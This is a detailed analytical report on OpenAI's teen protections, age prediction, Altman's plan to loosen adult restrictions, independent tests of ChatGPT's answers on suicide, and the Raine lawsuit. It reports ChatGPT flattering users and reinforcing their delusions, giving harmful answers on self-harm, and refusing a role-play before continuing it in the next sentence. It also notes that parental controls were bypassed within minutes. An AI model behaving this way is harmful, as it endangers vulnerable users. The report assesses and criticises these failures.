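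Raine cited an early test in which a Washington Post columnist got past the controls within minutes. In November 2025, testers at the Family Online Safety Institute called the protections "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content", according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026). OpenAI joined the institute in 2026. In July of that year, it announced in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that it had extended alerts to cases where it had closed a teenager's account over violent threats.

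On August 18, 2026, OpenAI brought these protections together in a teen version of ChatGPT, which it described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The company also promised alerts about eating disorders, which went live on September 10.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how well this works. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. In one experiment, they created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent account and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

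Longer tests did produce some parent alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one account registered to a 13-year-old, and psychiatrists had judged that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. The second delay is longer than the window the suicide-prevention experts described. After the launch, 450 prompts from another account produced two alerts, and both arrived within an hour of testing on those topics. None of the post-launch alerts showed when the conversation had happened.

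The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That may be right, but a delay in activating alerts could explain part of the result. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and added this to its help page only afterwards. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, though others had been linked for longer. The testers also didn't try a first disclosure on an account with months of ordinary use, which is probably the most common case in real life. Even so, ChatGPT did worse than the mental health apps for teenagers that the institute tested, where the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

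ChatGPT's answers to teenagers were better than its alerts. The institute's clinicians judged much of the content to be sound, and the model generally didn't provide self-harm methods. Among 201 prompts that warranted a crisis response, the share of answers urging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent after the launch. But the share naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent, and from 88 to 77 percent on prompts about suicide and self-harm. Other changes to the underlying model over the summer could explain some of these differences.

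These results also show that OpenAI hasn't followed Altman's fiction rule exactly. ChatGPT does talk to teenagers about suicide and usually directs them to an adult, which is probably better than refusing to discuss it. It is less reliable with creative writing. When testers asked for a role-play in which a woman threatens to harm herself, ChatGPT declined in one sentence and continued the scene in the next.

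OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

### Age prediction since then

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026, four months after Altman's post. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an ID through an outside company, Persona, which deletes the images within seven days and doesn't share them with OpenAI. This answers part of the privacy objection, but the system still has to analyze people's behavior before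 anyone verifies their age.

The more evidence OpenAI demands before treating someone as an adult, the fewer teenagers get the adult version, but the more adults it restricts by mistake. Altman promised to err towards restriction. Some adults were put in teen mode, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported, and they resented having to prove their age.

But the system also misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time at one point, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Engadget put the number of teenagers using ChatGPT each week at around 100 million, so the system could misclassify millions of them. Fewer should get the adult version, because those who give their real age at sign-up go into the teen version automatically. OpenAI told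 the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT would detect a child who signs up as an adult. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and, over seven days, sent about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty and needing lifts from parents. ChatGPT didn't move any of the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

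A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and adults' complaints show that it does sometimes switch accounts. But a user who says he is 13 is surely the kind of doubtful case in which Altman promised to play it safe. The failure also resembles the Raines' allegation about Adam's age in ChatGPT's memory.

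## October 2025: looser restrictions for adults

On October 14, 2025, four weeks after his post on teenagers, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's restrictions for adults. He said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems behind those restrictions. Eight days later, the Raines' lawyers included the post in their amended complaint. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a warmer personality that autumn but never launched the erotica that had drawn most of the attention to the post.

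### The post and the clarification

Altman began by saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and conceded that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He didn't say what the restrictions were or when they began. He wrote that OpenAI had since "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and, with new tools, could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He gave no figures and didn't describe the tools or the exceptions.

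He then said that within weeks, users would be able to choose a ChatGPT personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. It could sound very human, use lots of emoji or act like a friend, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". In December, with age checks more fully in place, OpenAI would allow more, "like erotica", for verified adults.

Some lawmakers wanted tighter restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* reported that Senator Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors. The press focused on the erotica, but the new personality matters more to the Raines' case because they allege that GPT-4o's human-like warmth made Adam depend on it.

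The next day Altman wrote that erotica was only one example of giving adults more freedom, and that he hadn't expected it to get so much attention. OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently" from others and did not plan to change its strict mental health policies, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025). He added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to age ratings for films.

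Altman's two posts are hard to reconcile. On Tuesday he said OpenAI was relaxing restrictions it had imposed because of mental health, but on Wednesday he said it was keeping its mental health policies. He probably meant that OpenAI would keep its rules for answering someone in crisis and remove limits on tone and content for everyone else, which only works if ChatGPT can tell who is in crisis.

The announcement also seemed at odds with an August podcast in which Altman said he was proud that OpenAI hadn't added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) contrasted the two in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. Written erotica on request is a different product from an avatar, but Altman had given the avatar as an example of something that would raise growth or revenue but work against OpenAI's long-term goals.

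### The case for treating adults differently

Altman's argument is better than his short posts make it look. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 percent of users in a given week, or roughly one in 670, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A rule written for that person also applies to the other 669, including novelists, nurses and people grieving a suicide. Societies don't usually restrict adults' access to books, films or alcohol based on what would be safe for the most vulnerable adult.

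Blanket limits may not protect the people they are meant for, because someone in distress who gets a refusal may leave ChatGPT for a less careful chatbot. If OpenAI can recognise a crisis and respond well to it, targeted help should do more good than a general ban and burden other users less. Altman also made the looser settings optional, so an adult who wanted a plain, impersonal assistant could keep one.

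The weak point is recognizing who is at risk. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector caught 90 percent of the people at risk and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else. With 800 million weekly users, it would flag about 8 million people by mistake and still miss 120,000 who were at risk. The false alarms support Altman's complaint about overcautious rules, but the missed cases are the reason for having rules that don't depend on detection.

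Age checks don't protect vulnerable adults, because they only identify minors. The coordinated California cases include the death of a 48-year-old. The film comparison is also weak, because a film doesn't adapt to a viewer's mood or remember what he said last month.

Users also do not divide neatly into those in crisis and those who are not. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes clinicians seeing a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A user could ask for a friend-like ChatGPT while well and become unwell while using it, so his earlier choice would be a poor guide to what is safe for him.

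### Objections from the family and from former staff

In the amended complaint, the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC called the post a "public victory lap" and denied both of its main premises. They argued that OpenAI had never made ChatGPT restrictive, because it had removed the safeguards that once stopped harmful conversations, and that it hadn't mitigated anything, because GPT-4o was still available to minors. They described the promised erotica as another way to draw users into an emotional relationship with the product.

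The first reply partly misses Altman's point. The lawyers' evidence concerns the Model Spec changes of May 2024 and February 2025, while Altman was probably describing limits that OpenAI added later, so both accounts could be true. The point about GPT-4o is stronger, since improvements to a newer default model do little for a teenager who is still using the old one. OpenAI had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which would reduce that problem if it worked reliably.

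Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, had helped ban erotica. He explained why in a New York Times article in late October, which DT Next also published as *Moral hazard*. A customer was using OpenAI's technology to run a text role-playing game, and one analysis found explicit sexual content in more than 30 percent of players' conversations. Some of it involved children or violence, and sometimes the AI had introduced it. Adler's team worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, especially users with mental health problems, and lacked the tools to manage that. They did not object to erotica itself.

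Adler wanted OpenAI to show that it had fixed the problems. In an interview quoted by GMX, he asked what was "the actual basis for us to understand that these issues have been fixed". He proposed regular public reports, perhaps quarterly. He pointed out that in spring 2025 the company had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and that it later admitted it hadn't tested for excessive agreeableness. He said such a test would have cost less than $10 in computing.

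The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* used his article to argue for binding laws instead of voluntary promises. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out and that erotic chats would be harmless for young adults. Altman's answer about protecting teenagers addresses only the first doubt.

### How far OpenAI had mitigated the problems

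On October 3, before Altman's post, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise and respond to distress better, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. OpenAI published the results of the update only on October 27, after both the post and the amended complaint.

The 0.15 percent figure comes from the same release. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the figure implies about 1.2 million people a week. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) makes the same calculation in rounder numbers. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could change the count a lot. The count covers users whose chats contain certain signs, so it is not comparable with the 1,500 deaths a week that Altman had estimated when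 speaking to Carlson.

OpenAI measured the improvement in three areas:

| | Users showing signs each week | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August to October version of GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

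The automated tests used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area, so their failure rates don't describe ordinary use. For real conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI estimated that answers that didn't fully meet its standards had fallen by 65 percent. It also estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In August, it had admitted that safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

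These figures support Altman in the ordinary sense of "mitigate", to make less severe. They don't show that it was safe to relax the restrictions, because OpenAI gave no starting rate for real conversations. A fall from 30 percent to about 10 percent is the same relative improvement as a fall from 3 percent to about 1 percent, but with 1.2 million people a week, the difference between the two is large. Adler similarly complained that the company hadn't published past figures on how many users were in distress.

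OpenAI also wrote the standards it used to grade the answers. The clinicians were a partial check, but they agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Their ratings also showed smaller gains than the automated tests. On psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell by almost 90 percent, while clinicians found 39 percent fewer bad answers. The two comparisons start from different models, so part of the gap may be real, but the clinicians' figure seems safer to rely on.

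The results on emotional reliance are the most relevant to Altman's plan. In August, GPT-5 failed half of OpenAI's tests in that area. In mid-October, less than two weeks after the fix, Altman promised a ChatGPT that would act like a friend.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1, with a warmer default tone, in November. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared it with other models on an existing set of test prompts and classed 44 percent of its answers on self-harm and suicide as harmful. The figure was 12 percent for GPT-5 and 29 percent for the later GPT-5.2. These results favour Ash, a competing mental health chatbot that scored 0.4 percent, so they need confirmation from researchers with no stake in it. That concern applies less to the comparison between OpenAI's own models, which suggests that harmful answers became more common after October but doesn't show that the warmer tone was the cause.

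Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a separate health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and ran each in 16 variants. A banner linking to the 988 crisis line appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions. It appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a specific method than for one who hadn't, even though having a method in mind indicates greater clinical risk. In one case, adding normal laboratory results to the description made the banner disappear from all 16 answers. ChatGPT could still recommend professional help in its text when the banner was missing.

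The largest independent test came in March 2026. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked each of five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times per question. Clinicians had already rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question. The ChatGPT app, running GPT-5.3, gave a direct answer to 35 of 600 very-high-risk prompts (6 percent) and 203 of 500 high-risk prompts (41 percent). The averages for all five apps were 5 and 48 percent, so ChatGPT was fairly typical.

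A direct answer isn't always harmful, and about three-quarters of the apps' direct answers to these riskier prompts also mentioned a crisis line or a professional. But Cantor and colleagues asked only single questions, and Adam's conversations went on for months. For such long conversations with adults, the best evidence of improvement still comes from OpenAI.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Altman's. OpenAI had reduced the problem by October 2025, but serious gaps remained, and the gains did not clearly persist in later models. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, also cites findings that answers about suicide from AI systems in general have improved over time, with important gaps at higher levels of risk.

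### What became of the adult-content plan

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In late March it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. The company said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) gave the same reason. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also cited its focus on other products.

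The reporting points to several further pressures:

- **Training.** When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.
- **Age checks.** In internal tests, the age prediction system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.
- **Mental health.** OpenAI's own advisers warned of unhealthy attachments. One feared a sexualised chatbot that would encourage suicidal users.
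- **Money.** Some investors saw "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. That same week, the company listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business.

OpenAI now wanted research on emotional attachment, the same danger that had led Adler's team to ban erotica in 2021. This largely vindicates Adler's objection and suggests that Altman announced a date before the company had answered a question its staff had raised four years earlier. On September 6, 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that there was still no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests. As of December 5, 2026, no launch is publicly known.

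### The exchange with Elon Musk

Altman commented on the deaths again on January 20, 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling out age prediction. Musk had shared a post blaming ChatGPT for nine deaths, five of them suicides, and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." According to NDTV, Altman defended ChatGPT within hours and criticised Musk's companies.

Altman complained that Musk had sometimes called ChatGPT too restrictive and was now calling it too relaxed. He wrote that almost a billion people used it and that "some of them may be in very fragile mental states". He said OpenAI felt a huge responsibility to do its best. Firstpost quotes him calling the cases "tragic and complicated situations that deserve to be treated with respect".

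Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and owned a competitor, so he had a stake in the warning. Altman's reply was more cautious than his October post, which had said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems. In the reply, he said only that OpenAI would keep trying to get this right.

### The remarks as evidence

In the amended complaint, Edelson PC reproduced Altman's October 14 post in full and quoted his Carlson interview twice, once on the purpose of the Model Spec and once on the 1,500 estimate. The lawyers presented the estimate as Altman's agreement that OpenAI faces an "epidemic", which he hadn't said. In their passages on the interview, they left out his statement that he was the person to hold accountable for ChatGPT's moral rules, although it would help their case more than the quotes they used. They also left out the October 15 clarification.

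The Raines would still have to get these remarks admitted at trial, because a complaint isn't evidence. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which means out-of-court statements offered to prove that their content is true. Section 1220 of California's Evidence Code makes an exception for a party's own statements when an opponent offers them against him. The exception applies whether he was speaking for himself or for his company, and whether or not the statement hurt him when he made it. Altman is a defendant, so his posts and interviews qualify. Section 1222 has a similar rule for people authorised to speak for a party, which should let the Raines use the same remarks against OpenAI.

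These exceptions only remove the hearsay objection. A judge can still exclude a remark as irrelevant, or because it would prejudice the jury far more than it would inform them. Altman could also ask to add the clarification under section 356, which lets the other side bring in a related statement if the jury needs it to understand the first one.

Section 1151 is a bigger obstacle because it bars evidence of precautions taken after an event when a party offers them to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. Without such a rule, a company might put off a safety improvement for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault. OpenAI's October 3 update came almost six months after Adam's death, so the Raines can't use it to prove that OpenAI had been careless before. The rule probably also covers Altman's statement that OpenAI made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive", if those limits also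 came after April 2025.

In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that section 1151 doesn't apply to strict product liability, because strict liability doesn't require proof of culpable conduct. The plaintiff blamed a vehicle accident on a gearbox made of aluminium alloy, and the court allowed the jury to hear that the manufacturer later switched to malleable iron. The court also thought a mass producer was unlikely to hold back an improvement and risk many more injuries just to keep evidence of it out of one trial.

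Under *Ault*, the Raines could use the October update to argue that a safer design had been possible. That would help them mainly against OpenAI, because the negligence claims, which fit Altman better, are subject to section 1151. The Raines would also lose this use of the evidence if the court decided that ChatGPT isn't a product. They could then offer the later measures only for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness who testified that nothing more could have been done.

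The plan to relax restrictions isn't a precaution, so section 1151 doesn't exclude it as evidence. The Raines' lawyers cite it to show OpenAI's "true motivations", which would matter for punitive damages. But it is weak evidence of what Altman was thinking in May 2024, and weaker still because OpenAI shelved the erotica. His acknowledgement of "serious mental health issues" is more useful, though he didn't say when OpenAI had learned of them. The January remark about fragile users has the same timing problem.

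The lawyers also rely on an earlier remark that they call an "admission". They quote Altman as saying that teenagers treat the chatbot like a therapist or life coach, and that "we haven't figured that out yet". He said this on Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, three months after Adam's death. In the full passage, he meant that OpenAI hadn't figured out whether such conversations should have the legal confidentiality that patients have with a doctor. The remark still shows that he knew by that summer that young people were confiding in ChatGPT, but "we haven't figured that out yet" isn't an admission about safety.
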